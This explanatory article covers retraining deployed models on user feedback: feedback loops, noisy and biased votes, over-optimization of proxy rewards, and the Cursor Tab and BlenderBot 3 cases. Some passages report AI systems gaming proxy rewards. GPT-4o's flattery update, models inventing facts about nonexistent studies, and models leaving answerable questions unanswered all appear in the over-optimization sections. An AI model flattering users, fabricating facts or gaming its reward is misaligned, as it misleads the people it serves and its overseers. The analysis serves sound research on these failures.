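# Updating a Deployed Model from User Feedback: Stability, Bias and Noisy Labels

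## What it means for a deployed model to learn from its users

A deployed model is a machine-learning model in everyday use outside the laboratory that built it. Most language models have stopped learning by then, and the developer leaves them unchanged until the next release. Some developers record how people react to the model's output and train the next version on those reactions. They do this by counting votes, tracking which suggestions people accept, or reading what people type next. The next version may follow within hours or after most of a year, depending on the product.

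Learning from users is attractive because their data match what people actually ask. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the Meta chatbot of that name, argued that paid annotators write whatever their instructions call for, which is unlikely to keep up with the public's changing wishes. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) documented how 32 products ask for feedback and described users' reactions as cheap, plentiful and potentially more representative than trained annotators' judgments. But users have not signed up to label data. Most never vote, some vote carelessly, and a few try to mislead the model.

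### The update cycle

Suppose a company runs a support assistant that answers 100,000 customer questions a day. Each answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and customers press one on 4 percent of answers, which gives the company 4,000 votes a day. This voting rate is realistic, since users voted on about 4.5 percent of the messages that BlenderBot 3 sent (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*).

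A customer asks how to cancel an order. The assistant's answer describes the wrong menu, and the customer presses thumbs-down. The company stores the question, the answer, the vote and the version of the model that produced the answer. The vote is a user signal, meaning any recorded reaction that serves as feedback, such as an edit or a follow-up message. A program turns the stored signals into labels ("good", "bad") or numerical rewards, and engineers train a copy of the model on them. This change to the model is called an update. The saved result is a checkpoint, which the company can test, release or restore. Engineers compare the checkpoint with the version in service on a set of test questions. If it passes, they release it, perhaps to a small share of customers first, and keep the old checkpoint in case they need to go back. The company then collects customers' reactions to the new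 version's answers.

The last step creates a feedback loop, because the model's outputs shape the reactions that its developer trains it on next. If an update makes the assistant more apologetic, most of the next week's votes will be on apologetic answers, and the company will learn little about how customers would have reacted to plain ones.

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this cycle mathematically. A learner deploys a rule for answering. Users either accept the rule or return a question that it gets wrong, and the learner revises the rule and deploys it again. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on what feedback users give. If each complaint includes the right answer, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to d, a measure of how rich the set of candidate rules is. If users only flag the mistake,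 as with a thumbs-down, the expected number can grow as d × k × log k, where k is the number of possible answers. For an assistant that picks among 50 standard replies, k log k is roughly 200. This gives a rough idea of how many times more rounds the learner might need without corrections, although the theorem gives only the growth rate, not the actual number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that every complaint is justified, which isn't guaranteed with real users.

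### What an update changes

An update changes the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it responds to any input. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual account, in which an agent learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. For the support assistant, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the next answer, and the policy is the probability that the weights give to each possible answer. The reward is the score the answer receives, which could simply be +1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for no rating.

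Training raises the average reward in many small moves called gradient steps. For each vote, the software works out how a slight change in every weight would alter the probability of the answer that the customer voted on. It then shifts all the weights a little, so that answers with a thumbs-up become more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less so. In its simplest form:

new weights = old weights + η × average of (reward × direction that makes the answer more likely)

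Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The average is taken over a batch, a group of examples processed together so that no single vote dominates. With batches of 200, a day's 4,000 votes give 20 gradient steps, and one update usually contains many steps.

The true outcome is whether the answer enabled the customer to cancel the order, but the company rarely observes this. Training instead raises a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true outcome. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers accept a substitute because nobody can write down what people want from a model as a formula, so they train on recorded preferences.

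Votes are explicit feedback, which users give to judge the output. Explicit feedback can also include a reason. BlenderBot 3 users who pressed thumbs-down could mark the message as off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or something else. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from things people do anyway, such as rephrasing a question. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues judged BlenderBot's messages by the length and sentiment of the replies that followed. Human evaluators found improvements in models trained this way, but some of the signals also made undesirable messages more common. Better feedback tends to be scarcer. A 2022 Interconnects essay, *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, ranked the careful judgments of paid raters highest in quality and lowest in quantity, and data from ordinary use lower in quality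 but far more abundant.

Preference training uses comparisons in which a rater, or sometimes a user, picks the better of two answers to the same question. A common method fits a score s to every answer so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). If the scores are equal, raters should choose A half the time, and if A scores one point higher, about 73 percent of them should choose it. The developer then trains the model towards answers with higher scores. Thumbs votes do not fit this scheme directly, because each vote rates a single answer. A thumbs-up on an answer about refunds and a thumbs-down on an answer about passwords do not show whether another reply would have been better for either customer. The developer has to use a training method that accepts single votes or collect comparisons separately.

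### Online learning, strict and loose

In the strict sense, an online learner updates as each observation arrives, so one example can affect the next prediction. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, built such a system with a small language model, training an adapter (a small set of extra weights beside a frozen main model) after every response. Serving and training over six responses of 64 tokens (word fragments) took 77 seconds when the server kept its intermediate calculations for the training step, and 114 seconds when a separate trainer had to redo them. Both methods produced identical weights, but keeping the calculations raised peak memory during serving from 3 GiB to 16 GiB. Derehag measured the time and memory that updating required, but did not test whether the updates taught the model anything useful.

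If the support assistant were updated after every vote, training would have to repeat the calculations behind the answer, because votes often arrive too late for the server to have kept them. On Derehag's hardware that takes about 14 seconds per vote, so 4,000 votes a day would occupy one graphics processor for some 15 hours. The company could afford this, at least for a model this small, but testing would be harder. It would produce 4,000 checkpoints a day and could not examine each one before the next customer used it. A malicious vote would also take effect at once, with no other votes to dilute it.

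Most systems therefore wait and train on many reactions together. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (2021), a survey, calls this an offline update and keeps "online" for updates made right after a user gives feedback. Everyday usage is looser. People often call a system online if its developer keeps collecting fresh reactions to the latest version and keeps training on them, even when hours or weeks separate the updates. The speeds differ enormously:

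- After every response: Derehag's experimental adapter.
- Continuously, with a delay: ByteDance's recommendation system Monolith trains on live data and periodically copies the new weights to the servers that users reach.
- Several times a day: Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers.
- Every night: the small models that Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained on simulated users' reactions.
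- After many months: BlenderBot 3, which Meta launched in August 2022 and whose retrained successor its researchers described in June 2023.

### Errors in the votes, and where the loop ends up

However quickly the model is updated, some of the labels will be wrong. These errors are called label noise, and it matters a great deal whether they are random or biased in one direction.

Suppose the support assistant has two styles. Plain answers solve the customer's problem 80 percent of the time and chatty answers 75 percent. Customers vote according to the result, except that one vote in ten is accidentally reversed. Plain answers then get 74 percent thumbs-up and chatty ones 70 percent. The errors narrow the gap from 5 points to 4, but the better style is still ahead, and more votes make its lead easier to detect. With 100 votes per style, chance moves the measured gap by about 6 points either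 way, enough to hide the lead. With 10,000 votes per style, chance moves it by about 0.6 points.

Suppose there are no slips, but 40 percent of the customers whose problem remains unsolved press thumbs-up anyway if the answer was friendly. Chatty answers then get a thumbs-up from 75 + 0.4 × 25 = 85 percent of customers, compared with 80 percent for plain ones. This is systematic bias, which is error in one direction. It does not average out, so ten thousand votes will make the company nearly certain that chatty answers are better, which is wrong.

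Real user votes contain many errors. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers re-examine each message in samples from BlenderBot 3. A majority rated as good 90 percent of the messages that users had liked, 83 percent of those without a vote, and 53 percent of those that users had flagged as nonsensical. These flags therefore carried some information, but most crowdworkers disagreed with more than half of them. The totals don't show whether the errors came from careless clicking or from a bias that many users share. To find out, someone would have to look at which good messages users flagged.

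Repeated updating from user feedback is stable if successive versions settle, with each update changing the model less than the one before. An assistant that turns terse after one update, draws complaints about missing detail, then turns long-winded after the next and draws complaints about length is unstable, even if each version is tolerable. Stability does not guarantee quality. An assistant that settles permanently on friendly answers that fail more often is stable, and its approval figures may even look excellent. The April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes for part of its reward.

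### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like an American teenager, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it down about 16 hours later, after it had posted many racist and sexist messages. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described Tay as an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Tay became a common example of what happens when a model learns from the public.

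The evidence that Tay learned its offensive behavior from users is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Users discovered that Tay would post whatever they typed after "repeat after me". In an interview on the radio station WCLK (2016), the reporter Alex Kantrowitz said that Microsoft had programmed this in as a game and that some of Tay's most awful posts came from it. Metz and Collins, in *To give AI the gift of gab*, also blamed a simple design flaw for most of the trouble. A program can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, because its weights need not change.

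Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, accepted that the command was part of the problem but added that Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from its interactions. Some offensive posts, including a denial of the Holocaust, appeared without the command. Those posts do not prove that Tay learned from its users either, because a model can produce such a sentence from its original training text. Showing that users had taught it to Tay would require comparing its answers to the same question before and after the trolls arrived. It is not publicly known how much, if anything, Tay learned in its 16 hours.

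BlenderBot 3 is far better documented. Meta put the chatbot on a public website in August 2022, and *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster et al., 2022) set out the plan to collect feedback on bad replies, improve the model, redeploy it and repeat. *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the chatbot turned offensive almost as soon as it was available, and that Meta defended the decision to release it. *BlenderBot 3* had stated in a footnote that training would run "in successive large batches" rather than online, so the offensive replies of those first days came from the model as Meta had launched it, provoked at most by the conversation at hand, and not from training on what users had said.

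The deployment eventually yielded more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback. Xu and colleagues later combined users' votes with crowdworkers' judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts whether a message is good. They used its predictions to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4 percent of the new model's responses as good, against 85.3 percent for the original. That is a large gain for one update, though some of it came from the crowdworkers' labels rather than the users' votes. The result doesn't show whether a fifth or tenth update would have kept improving the model or begun to undo the gain.

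## Why a learning loop becomes unstable or biased

Later updates can do harm even if the first one helped. By then, customers may have adapted to the assistant, or the votes waiting to be used in training may be about a version the company has already replaced. Customers may also see only a narrow range of answers, and training may have pushed the model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. Each problem shows up differently in the company's records, so an operator can often tell them apart.

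### When the model changes its own data

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence their own target. They studied a developer who releases a model, fits a new one to the data that the release produces, releases that one, and so on. Whether this retraining settles depends on three numbers:

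- Sensitivity, ε. When the model's parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. The shift is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- Smoothness, β. The slope of the loss (the error that training reduces) changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point change by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ. The loss curves upwards everywhere by at least γ, like a bowl without a flat bottom, so it has exactly one lowest point.

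If two versions of the model have parameters that differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, and the gradients in their next training runs differ by at most εβ. When the loss has curvature γ, this moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this distance is less than one unit, so each retraining brings any two versions closer together. The sequence then converges to a single stable point, a model that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged.

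Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which retraining never converges when ε is at least γ/β, or when the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity. Retraining can still converge on some problems that the guarantees don't cover. In their simulation of loan applicants who adjust their details to get a better result from a credit-scoring model, retraining by single gradient steps converged at low sensitivities, although every sensitivity they tried lay outside the guarantee for that method.

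Suppose the support assistant's customers get used to a certain level of detail. The level at launch is 0, and customers on average want 1 + e × the current level (this formula and all the assistant's numbers in this section are invented). The company measures what customers want and trains the next version to supply it. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if e is between −1 and 1.

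With e = 0.5, the level goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2, because customers who get 2 want 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With e = 1.2, it goes from 0 to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps rising. A level of −5 would stay the same, but from any other level, each update multiplies the distance from −5 by 1.2. If customers want less detail the more they get, e is negative. With e = −1.2, the level goes from 0 to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, so the assistant alternates between too much detail and too little, and the error grows with each update.

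An operator can recognize this mechanism by dividing each update's change by the previous one. In the convergent case, the changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the ratio is 0.5. In the divergent case, they are 1, 1.2 and 1.44, so the ratio is 1.2. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that when people respond in this linear way, two successive changes are enough to work out the strength of the feedback and the stable point. The ratio is noisy with real votes and misleading if customers' wishes are also changing for outside reasons, such as a new product. Still, several updates in the same direction that don't get smaller are a warning of instability.

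Data that the model does not influence weaken the feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if such data make up a share α of the total, the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by (1 − α). Suppose e = 1.2 and half the company's data come from people who have never used the assistant and always want a level of 1. The effective e falls to 0.6 and the level settles at 2.5. If only a quarter of the data come from such people, the effective e is 0.9 and the loop is still stable, but the level settles at 10, which hardly anyone would have asked for at launch.

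A stable model may not be the best one, even by the developer's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads rises with the predicted chance. In one version, the stable model predicts heads 75 percent of the time, which matches the true rate. A model that predicted 83 percent would push the true rate up to 77 percent. Its prediction would be wrong, but its average squared error would be lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining never finds this model because it always moves the prediction towards the observed rate. A company might not want this model anyway, since making customers more predictable doesn't necessarily help them.

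### Why language models do not fit the theory

A language model's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. Many settings of the weights produce the same answers, so there is no single lowest point. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and they have to train on a finite sample of the data. When Perdomo and colleagues replaced the full data distribution with a finite sample, their guarantee required a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, which is impractical for text.

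Hardt avoids the convexity problem by following the model's predictions instead of its weights, but most of the analysis assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible fit. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language models that help produce their own training data. It treats sampling error as the main difficulty, because an error in one update changes the model, which then changes the data for the next update.

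The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that earlier models don't affect how customers behave, so the same model always produces the same data, whenever the developer releases it. But there is some evidence that language models change the people who use them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. It also reports that models alter the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. A company learning from users' edits may therefore be training on text that a language model has already altered, though these findings don't show that the writers' opinions changed permanently.

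*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if a model's outputs change users' preferences. In each round, the model offers several outputs and a user picks one. The developer retrains the model on the picks, and users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

The effect of a slight preference compounds over successive updates even if customers' tastes don't change. Suppose the assistant offers two drafts of every answer, and half of all drafts are chatty. Customers who see one draft of each style pick the chatty one 55 percent of the time, so 52.5 percent of all picks are chatty. The next version, trained on those picks, produces chatty drafts at the same rate. After about 30 rounds, about 95 percent of drafts are chatty. This happens sooner if exposure also makes customers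 like chatty drafts more.

Wei and colleagues proved that when the developer trains only on users' picks, almost any output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough share and users' tastes already favour it. They call this winner lock-in, and it makes the loop's outcome depend on its starting point. Mixing in enough fixed reference data, such as answers written by people, leads to the same outcome from every starting point. Their general bound on how much selection magnifies differences guarantees this only if users' picks make up less than a sixth of the training data, and much less if small differences between outputs strongly affect what users pick. The bound covers the worst case, so less reference data may be enough in practice.

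Hardt is more optimistic about loops in which nobody selects among the outputs. If 20 percent of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a fifth every round. The gap shrinks much more slowly if all the old generated text stays in the pool. With new data added in the same proportions, going from 10 rounds to 100 removes only about 37 percent of the gap that remained after round 10.

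If users have come to prefer answers like the current model's, an old checkpoint will get worse ratings when it is restored than it got when first deployed. New and long-standing users may also rate the same answers differently, although the two groups could differ for other reasons.

### Votes that arrive too late

Even customers with fixed tastes cannot steady the loop if the company acts on old complaints. Suppose that answers are 100 words longer than customers want, and that each update overreacts a little, changing the length by 1.2 times the error that the complaints reveal. If the complaints concern the current version, then:

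next error = current error − 1.2 × current error = −0.2 × current error

If each update corrects by 1.2 times the error, answers that were 100 words too long become 20 words too short, then 4 too long, then 0.8 too short. The overcorrection does little harm because each error is a fifth the size of the one before. The error shrinks toward zero for any correction factor between 0 and 2.

Now suppose that the company needs a whole update cycle to process votes, so each update corrects the error of the version before the current one:

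next error = current error − 1.2 × previous error

If the answers in the first two versions are both 100 words too long, the errors in successive versions are 100, 100, −20, −140, −116, 52, 191, 129, −101 and −255 words, where a negative number means the answers are too short. The third version's answers are already slightly too short, but the complaints in the queue are about the second version, so the company shortens the answers again.

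If each error is r times the one before, then r² = r − 1.2, which gives r = 0.5 ± 0.975i. Because r is complex, the errors oscillate. The size of r is √1.2, or about 1.095, so the swings grow by about 9.5 percent per update, and a full swing from long to short and back takes nearly six updates. For any correction factor c above 1/4, the size of r is √c, so with one cycle of delay c has to stay below 1, half the limit without delay. With two cycles of delay, the limit falls to about 0.62.

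Delayed feedback causes slow swings, with a few updates in one direction followed by a few in the other. When a company overreacts to current feedback, the error instead changes sign at every update. Delay does not arise in the model of Braverman and colleagues, where every complaint concerns the rule currently in use. A company can get closer to that situation by storing the model version with each vote and waiting for votes on the current version before it trains again. If the swings then shrink, delay was probably the cause.

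### Answers that customers never see

Customers can rate only the answers they see, so a company that stops using a style also stops learning how well it works. Suppose the company uses the chatty style, which succeeds 75 percent of the time, and tries the plain one on 20 people. Even if everyone votes accurately and the plain style's true success rate is 80 percent, it will get 14 or fewer thumbs-up about one time in five. If the company then drops the plain style, its recorded success rate will stay at 70 percent or less because there will be no new votes to correct it. A rating that is too high tends to be corrected, because the company shows that style more often and collects more votes on it.

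The distortion is much stronger if a system counts what it finds without allowing for where it looked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force patrolling two areas as an urn of balls in two colors, one for each area. Each day the force draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the patrol discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of that color. When both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random level, and the starting balls determine how likely each level is. Starting with one ball of each color makes every split equally likely. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

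Ensign and colleagues then set up the urn with data from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the second-highest area with 379. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so patrols in proportion to drug use would spend 56.7 percent of their time in the first. Across 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first area. Adding crimes that residents reported themselves reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the simulated residents reported crime at its true rate.

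Discarding part of the data fixed the problem. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the correction drops 90 percent of the incidents police discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other area. This crudely adjusts for propensity, the probability that the system observed an outcome. It made the urn settle near the right split. In one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, predictions had varied wildly from run to run, but with the same correction they fluctuated around the right split. The correction assumes that police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

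Recommendation systems also get no feedback on videos they don't show, because nobody can watch them. Hardt analyzes a hypothetical platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions most prominently, which raises their actual watch time. If 90 percent of the response comes from the display and 10 percent from the quality of the video, repeated retraining still makes the predictions track quality, but slowly. Each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so about 10 percent of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

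This result differs from the policing one because Hardt's platform estimates watch time per showing and keeps showing every video at least occasionally, while the urn adds up total discoveries. The ranking can still be wrong if prominence helps some videos more than others. Suppose video A has quality 1 and a feedback strength of 0.5, and video B has quality 0.8 and a strength of 0.7. The predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for A and 0.8/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 2.7 for B, so the worse video stays ranked first however often the platform retrains.

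Sending all the traffic to one option is less obviously wrong for a support assistant than for a police force, because the company may just want the best style. But some customers may be better off with the other style, and the company can't find that out once it stops showing it. The symptom is that one style's share of traffic keeps rising while its approval rate per answer stays flat and the alternatives get fewer and fewer votes. The company can test whether a retired style deserved its old rating by showing it to a small random group of customers.

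### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Training can also go wrong even when the votes are recent and cover every kind of answer. One way is over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the true outcome has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, so the researchers could check the "true" reward at any point. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained other reward models on those labels as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward.

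They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the new and old models assign to the new model's outputs. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in true reward followed one of two formulas:

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy reward picks one;
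- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a sets the early gain and b sets the damage that builds up with distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to outputs unlike those from which the proxy learned. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the proxy will keep scoring them higher after extra length has stopped helping. Simple random error in the proxy would not make the true reward fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward rises on average by half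 as much as the proxy. Training a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing answers by it cannot make them worse on average. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the behaviors that training increases.

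In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in proxy reward came with no matching gain in true reward. True reward leveled off, and they credit the penalty with keeping it from falling.

Two of their proxies were trained on the same pool of preference data and each judged 79.8 percent of test comparisons correctly, yet they led to opposite faults. Models trained against one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests, though they had already done so in 83 to 95 percent before this training. Models trained against the other left 67 and 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent. A proxy's accuracy on test comparisons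 is therefore a poor predictor of which behavior it will encourage.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50 to 33 percent. A larger test after training gave stronger evidence of the decline. Out of 320 cases, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had also grown longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

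How far a developer can usefully optimize the proxy depends on how much feedback it has. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived that the largest achievable true gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 4,000 comparisons to 400,000 therefore raises that maximum by only about 25 percent, even if K is large enough not to be the limit. Letting K grow faster than log M brings no further true gain and risks over-optimization.

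Aouad and colleagues tested the part about M with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula fitted well, even when random errors reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. But those errors were most likely on close calls and did not favor any particular style, so the result does not apply to systematic bias.

Collecting fresh feedback as the model changes helps, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the company uses k reward models in succession over the same total distance d, this adds b × d × log k to the true reward. Going from one reward model to two adds 0.69 × b × d, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.1 × b × d. They did not test the simplifying assumptions behind this calculation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization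 by less each time.

None of this covers the gap between what people reward and what they need, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their experiments. For a company that learns from votes, this may be the largest gap, as with GPT-4o's flattery. An operator can detect it only with a measure that training does not use, such as whether the customer's order was actually canceled. The gap shows when that measure stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Approval rates don't reveal it because they rise along with the proxy.

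## Choosing which user reactions to reward

The gap between what people reward and what they need depends partly on which reaction the company trains on. Besides voting, the support assistant's customers copy text from answers, ask the same question again, complain, carry on chatting or leave without a word. The company can compare these signals by how common they are, how late they arrive, whether the user could check the result before reacting, and what else, besides a better answer, would improve them.

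### Comparing the candidates

Users rarely give deliberate ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "love" reaction, a heart emoji. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) reports 65 thumbs-down votes, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. The same conversations contained 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones, which together outnumber the thumbs-down votes by more than 200 to 1.

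The common signals are harder to interpret. A customer may repeat a question because the answer failed or because they want another version of a good answer. Hong and colleagues point out that someone may share an answer because they like it or to complain about it.

Silence is the most common reaction, and counting it as even a mild negative penalizes good answers that users aren't inclined to copy. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a user copies an answer only if the answer was good and the user is inclined to copy that kind of answer. Suppose the support assistant satisfies 80 percent of customers who ask for a tracking link and 80 percent of those who ask whether a delay is normal (the assistant's numbers in this section are invented). Half of the satisfied customers in the first group copy the link, but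 only 2 percent of those in the second copy the reassurance. If the company treats every uncopied answer as bad, the link answers score 40 percent and the reassurances 1.6 percent. Yet 67 percent of the customers who didn't copy the link were satisfied, as were 80 percent of those who didn't copy the reassurance.

Users who have checked an answer usually react later than those who haven't. A customer can vote on cancellation instructions before trying them, while a customer who comes back the next day knows whether they worked. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer partly on later reactions. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026). In an A/B test, which assigns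 users to versions at random, the updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3 percent faster, which may have reduced complaints by itself.

| Signal | How common? | How late? | Could the user check? | What else would improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs vote | Rare | Seconds to minutes | Often not yet | Flattery, a confident tone |
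| Love reaction | Very rare | Seconds to minutes | Often not yet | Warmth, saying goodbye |
| Accepted suggestion | Almost every suggestion gets a yes or no | Seconds | Can read the code but has not run it | Short, obvious suggestions |
| Edit that survives | Almost every accepted edit | Minutes to days | Often, by running the code | Harmless padding, code that nobody revisits |
| Fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | Open complaints are rare, repeated questions common | Minutes to hours | Often | Users giving up and leaving |
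| Continued conversation | Common | Minutes | Sometimes | Incomplete answers, unsolved problems |
| Silence | Most common | Only after a cutoff that the company picks | Unknown | Almost anything |

The same signal can indicate success in one product and failure in another. A long conversation may be a success for an entertainment chatbot, but a customer who is still talking to a support assistant after 20 messages probably still has an unsolved problem.

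### Cursor Tab's 25 percent threshold

Accepted suggestions score well on the first two questions. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, handling over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or just keeps working. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains on these reactions.

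Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25 percent. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

If the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.4, making the suggestion earns the model 0.15 on average. If p is 0.1, it loses 0.15. Showing nothing always earns 0, so a model that maximizes the reward makes a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. Rewards of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection would set the threshold at t instead. If Cursor gave 1 for an acceptance and 0 for everything else, the average reward for a suggestion would be p, which is never negative, so showing nothing would never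 earn more than making a suggestion.

The training data do not contain p, only individual acceptances and rejections. Cursor handles this with a policy gradient, a method for estimating how a small change in the model would change its average reward. Let q be the probability that the model shows a particular suggestion. The average reward per request is q × (p − 0.25), so each unit of increase in q changes it by p − 0.25. To estimate this slope without knowing p, divide the reward for each suggestion shown by q and average over all requests, counting 0 whenever the model showed nothing. The suggestion appears in a fraction q of requests, so q cancels:

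q × (p − 0.25) / q = p − 0.25

The policy gradient theorem extends this to every weight in the model. It leads to the update rule from the first section, which multiplies the reward by the direction that makes the answer more likely. That direction is the gradient of the answer's log probability. The logarithm accounts for the division by q, because the slope of log q is 1/q.

The cancellation works only with on-policy data, which come from the same version of the model that Cursor is training. If an older version showed the suggestion 60 percent of the time and the current one shows it 30 percent of the time, the estimate is twice as large as it should be. This error differs between suggestions, so an update on old data can move the model in the wrong direction. Cursor therefore releases a new checkpoint and collects fresh reactions for each training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours,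 long enough for 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new model made in the same situations, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Programmers were interrupted less often and still got about as many useful suggestions, provided that the accepted suggestions were as useful as before.

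The simple reward can favor a less useful suggestion. A closing bracket with a 90 percent chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.65, while a ten-line function with a 50 percent chance gets 0.25, even though the function would save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes a suggestion's size into account.

### What Copilot's acceptance rate missed

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a study of 535 programmers' reactions to 168,000 code suggestions, had already shown that rewarding acceptance can favor partial completions over complete pieces of code. It instead defined a suggestion's value by its effect on the total time needed to write the code.

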